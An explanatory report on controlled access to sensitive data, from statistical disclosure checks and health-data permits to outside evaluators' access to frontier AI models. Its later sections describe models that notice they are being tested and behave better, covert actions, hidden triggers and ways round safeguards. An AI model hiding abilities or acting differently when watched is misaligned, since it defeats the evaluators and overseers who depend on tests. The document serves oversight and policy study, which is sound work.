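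The project needs separate approval. The researcher explains what she wants to find out, how, and which data she needs. ONS staff check that the study is feasible, an ethics centre assesses it, and the department that owns the data has to agree. The UK Statistics Authority then accredits the project on behalf of an independent panel, which examines riskier proposals itself. If she later wants more data, she has to submit a change request, which goes through the same review.

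She then works inside the system, on records that staff have stripped of names and other direct identifiers. Each data owner decides where she may work. ONS lets researchers use some datasets from home, at a registered address, and others only in a locked room with a secure terminal. They may not use a phone there except to receive login codes, and nobody may log in from outside the United Kingdom.

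When a researcher has a result, she submits the file for staff to check before it leaves. She can take out tables, charts, reports and code. She may use machine learning, but ONS doesn't let her export the trained model, because it can retain details of the records it learned from and a checker can't find them by inspecting the weights.

### What each of the Five Safes guards against

ONS organises these rules under five headings, the "Five Safes", which many other secure research environments have adopted.

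| Heading | What the office requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Trained and accredited researchers | Carelessness, and users nobody can hold responsible |
| Safe projects | Ethical research with a public benefit | A trustworthy person using the data for a purpose the public would object to |
| Safe settings | Secure technology and approved places | Theft, copying and onlookers |
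| Safe data | Removal of direct identifiers | A researcher learning whose record she is reading |
| Safe outputs | A check on every result | A reader of the published work identifying someone |

ONS considers all five together when it decides whether to allow access, so strength under one heading can make up for weakness under another. For example, removing names from a detailed medical record is weak protection, because an unusual history can identify a patient. ONS can still accept that risk if the only people who see the record are trained for it and cannot copy it, but it would not accept putting the same file on a public website.

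All five headings are based on the assumption that the danger is to the people in the data. A result that identifies nobody can pass the last check even if it shows how to make a virus spread faster.

### Twelve patients, then eleven

As a basic rule, the checkers let no count of fewer than 10 people leave the system, though data owners can ask for a higher or lower minimum. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), which covers research on English school and social care records, explains that 10 is high enough to protect confidentiality in a range of datasets and easy for staff to check. It applies the same minimum to averages.

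Suppose a researcher studies drug-resistant tuberculosis in a small town under rules like these. She has two tables, one covering every patient and one that leaves out a clinic because she doubts the quality of its records.

| | Patients | Average age | Average units of alcohol a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town | 12 | 50 | 10 |
| Without the clinic | 11 | 49 | 8 |

Both tables pass, because 12 and 11 are above the minimum. But a reader who has both can subtract one from the other. The 12 patients have a combined age of 600 (12 × 50) and the 11 have a combined age of 539 (11 × 49), so the clinic's only patient is 61. The same subtraction for alcohol gives 120 − 88, or 32 units a week. Anyone who knows a 61-year-old man treated for tuberculosis at that clinic would learn that his infection resists the drugs and that he drinks heavily.

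Either table alone would look fine to a checker, so checkers have to compare results. The Department for Education requires this for regressions, which are statistical estimates of how one thing varies with others. A researcher may not take out successive regressions if the numbers of people in them differ by less than 10.

That rule would block the second tuberculosis table, because the two tables differ by a single patient. She couldn't satisfy it by leaving out more clinics, because removing ten patients would leave a table of two. She could cover the whole county instead, or round the counts to the nearest five, as the department requires for data linked to higher education records. Rounding would make both counts 10, so a reader couldn't tell from them whether the clinic had any patients. She would still have to drop the averages, because they would reveal a good deal even without exact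 counts.

Subtraction can work on any two groups that overlap. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, one table uses the age bands 0–4 and 5–9, and another uses 0–5 and 6–10. The difference between the first bands is the number of five-year-olds. A reader can also often recover a small number hidden in a table from the row total, so statisticians hide a second number as well.

Checkers can only compare results they know about. If another team published the figure of 12 last year, a checker might clear the figure of 11 without realising that this would make both figures public. Using the same areas and age bands in every table avoids the problem, but stops researchers from studying groups that cut across those bands. The guidance accepts that nobody can eliminate the risk.

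### A review with written rules

Output checking is a form of pre-publication review in which the checker assesses only whether a result could disclose confidential data. A table with high enough counts can be released whether it shows that a government policy worked or failed.

The criteria are also public, so a researcher can predict which tables will fail and redesign them. If she thinks a checker has made a mistake, another person with access can recount the patients. Former CIA officers who suspected that reviewers had cut their books to avoid embarrassment had no comparable way to find out. For one set of linked records on pupils and offenders, the Department for Education and the Ministry of Justice ask to see publications ten working days in advance. Under the agreement, researchers may publish all their findings without interference, provided they comply with its terms and the departments'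 legal duties.

A researcher who wants an exception has the burden of proving that a low count identifies nobody, even in combination with statistics already published, and that her research needs the count. The American rule for film censorship put the burden on the censors, who had to go to court and justify each ban. Putting it on the researcher seems reasonable here because research is rarely about a single patient. The burden is heavier for people who study rare diseases or small islands, where almost every count is low.

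Some conditions on the same data go beyond protecting individuals. A researcher who uses the department's records under the Digital Economy Act 2017 may not identify a school, even in a figure covering hundreds of pupils, because the policy treats schools and universities as data subjects. If she gets the records under education legislation, she may name a school if the department agreed to this when she applied. The department also promised not to hold schools to account for results from 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted exams, so researchers may not take out results for individual schools from those years. There are fair reasons for that promise, but the rule protects schools from criticism, and a school's average would not expose any pupil.

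Researchers using data on children in social care need the department's written consent to publish any analysis outside their agreed use of the data. Output checking is therefore a narrow review only if the contract that comes with the data also gives the data provider narrow control over publication.

### European data permits

In Britain, the department that owns the data has to agree to each project, so it can block research it doesn't want done. The European Union has taken that decision away from the data holder, at least for health records. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space, which covers both the use of records to treat patients and their "secondary use" for purposes such as research, policy and statistics.

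Under the rules for secondary use, hospitals, public biobanks and many other holders must make data available. In each member state, a public authority called a health data access body decides on applications. According to *European Health Data Space*, a summary by the Italian company noze, applicants must specify the purpose, the data and the security measures. The authority gives reasons for its decision, and the applicant can appeal. If the authority approves the application, it issues a data permit, and the researcher works in a secure environment and can take out only aggregate results. Patients have a right to opt out.

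Companies that hold data can't refuse to share it just by calling it a trade secret. According to Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*, they have to identify which parts qualify for protection and justify the claim to the authority, which then decides what safeguards to apply.

The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of it does not apply yet. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* gives 26 March 2027 as the first general date of application. The rules for secondary use start in March 2029 for most types of data, and in March 2031 for the rest, including genomic data. If the tuberculosis patients in the earlier example were in the EU, researchers could apply under these rules for the patients' clinical histories two years before they could apply for the patients' DNA sequences.

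### Six excluded countries

In the United States, the NIH also controls researchers' access to data through committees that consider each request. The NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced on 2 April 2025 that, from 4 April, the agency would refuse access to every institution in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the ban covers subjects including cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health and adolescent brain development. The ban also ended projects already under way, so a Chinese team could lose its data even if a committee had approved its project on its merits and the team had done nothing wrong.

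Four days after the ban began, a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data took effect, carrying out an order President Biden issued in February 2024. Ropes & Gray's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025) explains that the rule forbids Americans to knowingly carry out certain data transactions with the same six countries or with "covered persons", such as companies controlled by those countries' citizens or governments. Genomic data count as bulk if they cover more than 100 Americans, and health data if they cover more than 10,000, even without names. The sequences of 400 American tuberculosis patients would therefore be bulk data, but their medical histories alone would not.

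In October 2025 the NIH extended its ban to Americans' blood, tissue and other samples collected or stored with help from its grants. UCSF's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)* notes that the ban applies even if nobody could identify the donor. The policy has narrow exceptions, which the holder must document. The NIH cannot impose the policy on samples that only past grants paid for, but it still "expects the research community to recognize the risks", according to Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025).

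Universities have to set up procedures for applying these rules, and some have been slow. The University of California, Los Angeles, announced only on 23 October 2026 that it would review researchers' plans to share data with the six countries. *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (2026), in the student newspaper the Daily Bruin, reports that two vice chancellors emailed the whole campus, encouraging staff to set up contracts for sending research materials and to consult the export control office before working with countries under US sanctions. The university did not immediately explain why it made the announcement so long after the rules took effect. More than a dozen other universities had also acted on the federal restrictions.

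Project review and country bans address different risks. A review committee can judge whether a plan is sensible and the applicant is competent, but it can't tell from an application whether a government will later demand the data. For example, a committee might approve an excellent Alzheimer's study at a Shanghai hospital, which may then have to hand over the files if the Chinese government demands them. This is the best argument for excluding a whole country, and it doesn't depend on distrusting that country's scientists.

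This argument is good when approved users download the data, as they have long done with much of the NIH's. It is much less convincing for a secure research environment, because the hospital would have no files to surrender. Its staff could still run searches for a government, but the system would record what they did and check what they took out. The NIH could have offered Chinese institutions this kind of access to its less sensitive data. That would have cost more than a ban, and the agency would still have had to trust the checks.

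A country ban also leaves gaps. The NIH ban depends on where the applicant's institution is, so someone who wants to pass data to Beijing can apply from a hospital in Toronto. The ban cannot recover files that Chinese teams downloaded before April 2025. China's controls on genetic data apply to recipients in every foreign country, so applying through a third country doesn't avoid them, but they add paperwork for everyone. The ONS restricts access by location too, but its ban on logging in from abroad applies to British researchers who are travelling as well as to foreigners.

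### Grading data by what an AI model could learn

In 2025 and 2026, a group of American and British researchers proposed controlled access for data that endanger the public rather than the people the data describe. Some AI models learn from biological data the way chatbots learn from text, and a model trained on certain measurements might help someone design a more dangerous virus. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" according to the abilities a model could gain from them.

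| Level | What a model could learn | Example | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing covered by the other levels | Most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Viral gene sequences | Logged, with limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Which species a virus can infect, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Tests of how well a virus binds to different tissues | Users with verified identities |
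| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or escape immunity | Infection rates in laboratory animals, linked to viral variants | Approved uses, with a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known forms | Measurements on enhanced variants | Advance screening, with a secure research environment |

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. When the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms, the model became poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. After some of the researchers behind the proposal trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, it got better at predicting withheld viral sequences and at spotting variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity.

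The second experiment shows why the group wants to control the data rather than rely on developers to leave them out. If the data are online, anyone can download Evo 2 and train it on what was left out. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes group member Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University as saying that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". She also said that developers currently have no expert guidance on which data are dangerous, so they have to guess.

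The proposal covers only newly created data, and enough old data may already be online to make the new controls pointless. Bloomfield and colleagues reply, in effect, that the most dangerous models will need measurements of what a virus does as well as sequences. Such measurements are expensive to make, so there is still data to protect. But they acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If that approach keeps improving, levels 2 to 4 will protect the wrong data, and they accept that they would have to revise the scheme.

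They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because health officials and vaccine developers need data quickly. This is sensible, but the data will stay public after the outbreak ends and will describe a virus already known to spread.

The group also wants clearer rules than the United States has had for dangerous research. It complains that under existing policies scientists must judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which different committees will judge differently. Yet its own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. Under its plan, Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn these descriptions into lists of virus families, data types and quantities. The scheme's fairness would depend on those lists, which nobody has written.

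Output checking would also be harder. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that checkers screen results for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions, and that researchers leave behind the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Checkers can pass or fail a tuberculosis table using a numerical threshold, but they would need expert judgement to decide whether a paragraph of advice would help someone enhance a virus, and two experts may well disagree.

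### Waiting times, refusals and disputes

According to ONS, projects took an average of 56 working days to go from application to approval in the year to September 2026, including the time researchers spent answering questions. Researchers then waited another 33 working days on average before they could use the data, though a few very slow cases raised that average and the median was 17. The two averages add up to 89 working days, or about four months. Accrediting a new researcher takes three to five weeks, according to Research Data Scotland's *Accredited researcher status introduced for Research Access Service applications*, but this can happen while the project is under review.

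There is less information about how long checkers take. One undated ONS bulletin gives five working days, which start again whenever the researcher answers a checker's question. Another, *Service updates*, gives a recent average of about 15. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) reports that the ONS tried to speed up checking in June 2024 by merging its separate procedures for drafts shared within a team and for final publications. The quarterly figures stop when the researcher gets her data, so they don't show whether the change worked.

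Evidence on refusals is worse. The ONS approval times leave out applicants who were refused or gave up. For the NIH, there are complaints about refusals but no refusal rates. Bloomfield and colleagues write that NIH committees can take months, that some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured lines of research, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. They want a guaranteed deadline and a neutral body to hear appeals, partly because the NIH funds much of the research that it polices. If a committee refuses without giving reasons, a researcher who suspects that it dislikes her hypothesis can't prove this from the refusal, and the committee can't easily disprove it.

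Checkers can also disagree. Statistics Denmark's *Output checking*, a set of training slides, lists consistency between checkers as a practical problem and calls the work labour-intensive. It suggests checking only a sample of results or charging researchers for the service. OpenSAFELY, a secure system for English health records, has two trained people review each request, according to its documentation. That should catch more mistakes, but it takes more staff time. The cost would rise further for biological data, because researchers would need to train large AI models inside the secure environment, and few laboratories could pay for the computers.

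It is hard to say how much protection all this work provides. A guide for the UK's Administrative Data Research Network (ADRN) reports very few problems in many years of managing research results, and calls the risk of disclosure negligible. The checks may explain that record, but it is also possible that hardly anyone tries to identify people from regression tables.

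## What outside evaluators can see of a frontier model

An AI developer that lets outsiders test its model is always the subject of their study, whereas a hospital that lets researchers analyse its patient records rarely is. The developer also usually decides what the evaluators may see. Evaluators who see too little may pass a dangerous model as safe, but those who see a great deal could leak the developer's trade secrets or help someone misuse the model, perhaps without meaning to.

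### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an outside team wants to know whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The team writes 100 questions about laboratory technique, puts them to the model and asks biologists to mark the answers. Even this simple test involves several kinds of evaluation data, and each would do different harm if it leaked.

| Part | Who usually holds it | What a leak could cost |
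|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and marking scheme | Evaluator | Developers can train on them, which spoils the test |
| Access to the model | Developer, which lends it | Misuse of an unreleased model, or imitation by a rival that collects its answers |
| Versions with safeguards removed | Developer | A capable model that refuses nothing |
| Reasoning traces | Developer | Material for a rival to train on |
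| Transcripts | Both | Dangerous answers, and the methods that produced them |
| Internal documents | Developer | Trade secrets and known weaknesses |
| Scores | Both | Embarrassment, and hints about where safeguards are weak |

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text many models write while working on a problem. It can help an evaluator tell whether the model couldn't answer a question or chose not to.

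The EU's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires companies that sign it to keep detailed descriptions of their models' design and of their own evaluations, and to give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The regulator can therefore obtain documents that no outside evaluator has seen.

Evaluators also hide test questions from developers, because a developer that had the 100 questions could train its model on them, even by accident. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US standards agency has started testing models on "blind" datasets for independent evaluation. But a developer can't check whether hidden questions are fair or whether the marking scheme has mistakes.

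It is also hard to keep test questions secret from the developer. Most evaluators reach a model through the developer's own servers, so the developer receives every question they ask. They depend on the developer's promise not to store or study those questions.

### Model, information and time

The EU code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues try to define it by separating three things a developer can give: access to the model, information about it, and time.

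An evaluator with black-box access can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

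Information covers the model's training data and deployment, and the developer's internal tests and safeguards. For internal tests, the least a developer can offer is a yes-or-no assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A developer could disclose more by describing its methods and sample sizes, and the most by sharing full reports and transcripts.

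Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including reasoning traces and versions without safeguards | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds activations, custom training methods and full access to safety filters |
| Developer's own test results | Assertions about them | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
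| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What an evaluator can establish | Whether there are obvious weaknesses | How capable the model is, and where its safeguards fail, with more confidence | The most accurate estimate of its abilities, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Release decisions that depend on the result |
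| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. An evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer questions, and so less time, to reach a reliable estimate. But some flaws, such as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, are very hard to find from outside, however many documents the developer provides. A team with only one week also can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents.

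AL1, labelled "minimal information", still requires disclosure of how the safety filters work and how well they perform. Charnock and colleagues write that this level gives too little time for evaluators to design their own tests, although evaluators would get at least 20 business days.

### How the levels fit the EU code

The last row of the table is the researchers' own interpretation. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". It defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as best at the time.

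This makes the standard partly circular. If every developer gave evaluators only black-box access, developers could call that accepted practice, and so best practice. But the access must also suit its purpose, so if a method plainly fails to detect the risk, a company couldn't defend it by pointing out that its rivals use it. Charnock and colleagues accept that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

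Other parts of the code are more specific. According to Charnock and colleagues, its appendices describe at least 20 business days for evaluation as appropriate for most risks and test methods. Evaluation teams should also get the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), training data and past test results, where appropriate. After release, outside evaluators must have access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to those versions' reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators need the same access before release, since the security risks are about the same.

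The code generally requires a company to use independent outside evaluators. According to the page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if it can show the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

### How a dangerous model passes a test

If the team can use only the version the public will get, the model might refuse 90 of the 100 biology questions, answer the other ten and get six right. The team would then report a score of 6 per cent and conclude that the model knows little of use to an attacker.

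The developer then lends the team a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which answers every question and gets 70 right. The first score fairly measured what an ordinary user would get, but it badly underestimated the model's ability. The second score is the relevant one if somebody finds a way round the safeguards after release. Evaluators call the first result a false negative because the test missed a dangerous ability that the model had.

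A test can miss a rare behaviour even in a model without safeguards. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a dangerous reply to a certain question. A team that asks the question 100 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that reply (0.999^100 is about 0.90). To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the team would have to ask about 3,000 times. If a million users later asked the same question, about a thousand would get the dangerous reply.

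With access to word probabilities, the team could calculate the chance of a specific short reply directly instead of waiting for it to appear, which would save a lot of guessing. This works less well when the reply is a long set of instructions, which a model can word in many ways, or when the reply depends on a long reasoning trace that differs each time.

Limited access can also lead evaluators to report a danger that isn't there. If they have no time to repeat a surprising result, they may not discover that it came from, for instance, a fault in the scoring software.

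### When a model notices the test

In those examples, the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators can no longer rely on this. Some models write in their reasoning traces that they are probably in a test, and behave better when they do. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

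Its best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. Disruption from the editing itself wouldn't easily explain why the two edits had opposite effects. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access couldn't have run this experiment, because it can't edit the model's reasoning.

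A model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic looked for such cases in its Mythos Preview model with probes, which detect patterns in a model's activations. Researchers build a probe by comparing activations from two contrasting sets of prompts. Anthropic found written signs of test awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent and unwritten signs at 6.5 per cent. On those figures, an evaluator who read only the traces would miss nearly nine in ten cases.

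A probe can make mistakes because the pattern it detects may only be correlated with test awareness. Outsiders would need access to the activations to check Anthropic's figures, which is essentially Apollo's point.

Apollo goes further and says evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and always affects the results. A rate of 6.5 per cent does little to support that assumption. It is sensible for tests of deception, where a model that recognises the test can pass by behaving well. It is less convincing for the biology questions, where a model would have to hide what it knows to lower its score. Recognising the test doesn't show that the model hid anything.

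Apollo asks for three things:

- Evaluators should at least get reasoning traces, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the model's activations.
- If a developer has a way of making its model less aware of being in a test, outside evaluators should be able to use it too.
- Outside evaluators should have access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

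The last is the easiest to apply, because nobody has to agree on an ideal level of access and the developer has already built the tools. Its weakness is that a developer that tests its own model badly would owe outsiders very little access.

Apollo wants the EU to recognise this access as the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues had placed full white-box access one step higher, because they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. Apollo has a reasonable case under the code's definition of the term, which covers the forefront of research as well as practice. Anthropic already uses these methods internally, so they are no longer speculative.

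### What access costs the developer

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes how its member developers work with outside evaluators. The developers want evaluators to receive only the information they need and to prove beforehand that they can protect it. They also want training data and weights to stay protected. According to the report, repeating a company's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power, and an exact repetition may be impossible if it would reveal the company's techniques.

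Charnock and colleagues add that outside evaluations take staff time. Employees have to set up secure access and supervise the visitors, and those with the right experience may be busy. A longer evaluation may also delay the release. If the company avoids the delay by giving evaluators an early version, it may change the model so much before release that they will have tested a different model from the one the public gets.

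The Forum gives no figures for any of this, so we cannot tell whether three more weeks of access would be a nuisance or a serious expense. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits may exceed the costs, since companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. But the companies agreed to the access they now give, and that is little evidence of whether deeper access would be worth it to them.

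The Forum's most persuasive point is that few experts know both how to draw out a model's hidden abilities and how to judge the result in a field like biosecurity. A developer could offer two months of white-box access to a team that has nobody free to use it. The shortage also makes the EU code's second exemption important, because a company may truthfully say that it found no qualified evaluator. Access is part of the remedy, though, because people can hardly become experts in white-box tests of closed models if no developer lets them try.

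### Three days, a week, three weeks

Some developers and evaluators publish how long a test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these figures from METR's reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the dates may contain errors.

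| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
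| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if the system card counts working days. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had a week to test each of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

None of these tests is reported to have lasted 20 business days. The GPT-5 test came closest. METR received the model four weeks (20 business days) before release but did its testing in three. On time alone, the other documented tests fall short even of AL1, the lowest level in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues. Five of the models in those tests came out after the EU published its code in July 2025.

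This doesn't prove that any company broke the code, which says 20 days is appropriate for most cases, not all. A company may also have given another evaluator more time without disclosing it. miclchen found no published length for many models' outside tests, so the table may not be typical of the industry.

Apollo received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 within two weeks of its release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was better than giving a hasty all-clear, but the public got the model without Apollo's assessment.

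Developers have given evaluators deep access more readily than they have given them time. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on models with reduced safeguards or none. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown CAISI and UK AISI how their safety filters are built, what weaknesses the companies know of and how the filters score particular messages. Both evaluators are government bodies, and a private team may not get the same access.

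### Thirty-nine experts on how access goes wrong

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) treat access as a security problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They ran a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, which held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Thirty-nine experts took part in the workshops or in individual consultations, including evaluators, security specialists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. Google supported the project. At least five of the people thanked in the paper, among them Markus Anderljung and Charles Foster, also co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, so any agreement between the two papers isn't fully independent.

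The task force lists seven risks of giving outsiders access to a closed model:

- *Model theft*: someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- *Capability reconstruction*: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
- *Model manipulation*: someone alters the model itself, for example to weaken its safeguards.
- *Safety bypass*: someone gets the model to ignore its safeguards without altering it.
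- *Accidental exposure*: a mistake makes sensitive material public.
- *Credential compromise*: someone steals an evaluator's login.
- *Access persistence*: an account keeps working after the evaluation has ended.

The most relevant real case is the accidental leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and all of it, including its weights, soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Most of the paper's other examples don't involve evaluators. They include a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets and a criminal who used Claude to write ransomware. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the risks are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

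They then rate each kind of access against each risk. The rating depends on what the evaluator can do.

| Risk | Sending questions | Reading the internals | Changing the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Sending questions gets a higher rating for safety bypass than reading the internals because "high" means the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. They rest largely on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

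The task force considered permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, but it found some risk in every kind, including black-box access. It concluded that developers should match protections to each evaluation instead of restricting access in every case.

Most of its proposed safeguards are familiar from other industries. Evaluators would get only the access their test requires, through accounts that expire automatically and need more than a password. The developer would log their sessions and could keep the model in an environment from which nobody can export it. Contracts would cover data destruction and breach reporting. Evaluators would train their staff, undergo vetting and store transcripts securely. The developer would be responsible for the technical measures, and most of the rest would be a joint responsibility.

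Many of these rules, especially the vetting of people and the closed setting, resemble the Five Safes that protect confidential records. They would also have prevented the LLaMA leak, or at least made it much harder, because the researchers would have used the model on Meta's computers without receiving a copy.

The RUSI task force uses the same three access levels as Charnock and colleagues, but its highest level, white-box access, includes the weights. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator can examine activations through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A company asked for "white-box" access may refuse because it thinks the evaluator wants the weights, when the evaluator only wants to examine activations. The task force's first recommendation is that everyone agree on common terms.

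### Testing a model without exchanging secrets

Sometimes neither side will trust the other with its secrets. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this situation. The partners will study ways to evaluate AI while keeping the data, the model or the test questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

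They plan to use OpenMined's software PySyft. It lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or copying it, as Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains. The researcher writes a program, the owner of the data approves and runs it, and the researcher receives only the result.

This protects the owner, but an evaluator who sends hidden questions to the owner has given them away. To protect both sides, they can use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. The announcement doesn't say which design CAISI will choose, but a test of the 100 biology questions could work like this:

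1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. Both inspect it.
2. The enclave's hardware confirms that it is running that program and no other.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the test.
5. The agreed result comes out, and the enclave deletes the rest.

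The evaluator never has the weights and the developer never sees the questions, but the two sides still have to choose carefully which results to release. If the result is just "6 per cent", the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer, so the score could be a false negative like the one in the earlier example. Separate totals for right answers, wrong answers and refusals would solve that problem and reveal little else. The developer also shouldn't have unlimited runs, since it could test many slightly different versions of the model and keep the one with the most reassuring score.

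This method suits a fixed set of questions better than open-ended testing, in which evaluators change their approach when they notice something strange in the model's answers. It is also hard to use at full scale. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools are still inefficient for very large computations, and that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

CAISI and OpenMined have announced research but no results so far. NIST says the work will help it measure things such as AI's effect on productivity, so the first uses may have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

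### From access to assurance

An evaluator could have full white-box access to one model and still know nothing about a more powerful one that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies. Besides testing models, auditors would look at how a company protects its secrets, how it divides its computing power between projects and how it makes decisions about safety. They would read its records and interview its staff.

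The proposal's four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) rate how much confidence an audit deserves. They are easy to confuse with the access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives.

AAL-1 matches the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more confidential information, depend less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

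That is a very demanding standard. Auditors would have to establish, for example, that the model they tested is the one the company runs, and that nobody removed an unfavorable document before they arrived. Financial auditors still miss frauds, even though they have had far longer to develop their methods.

Some information may be too sensitive to show an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read such material and summarize it for the auditor. This could help with a large archive, but if the system belongs to the company under audit, the auditor has to trust the system to report that company's failings.

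An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. The proposal would have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change quickly, with full reviews at longer intervals and after a major release or a serious incident.

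Paying evaluators without compromising their independence remains difficult. The EU code counts an evaluator as independent only if it does not depend financially on the company. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet that test, and there are only a few frontier developers to work for. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on funding audits in ways that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

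## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish

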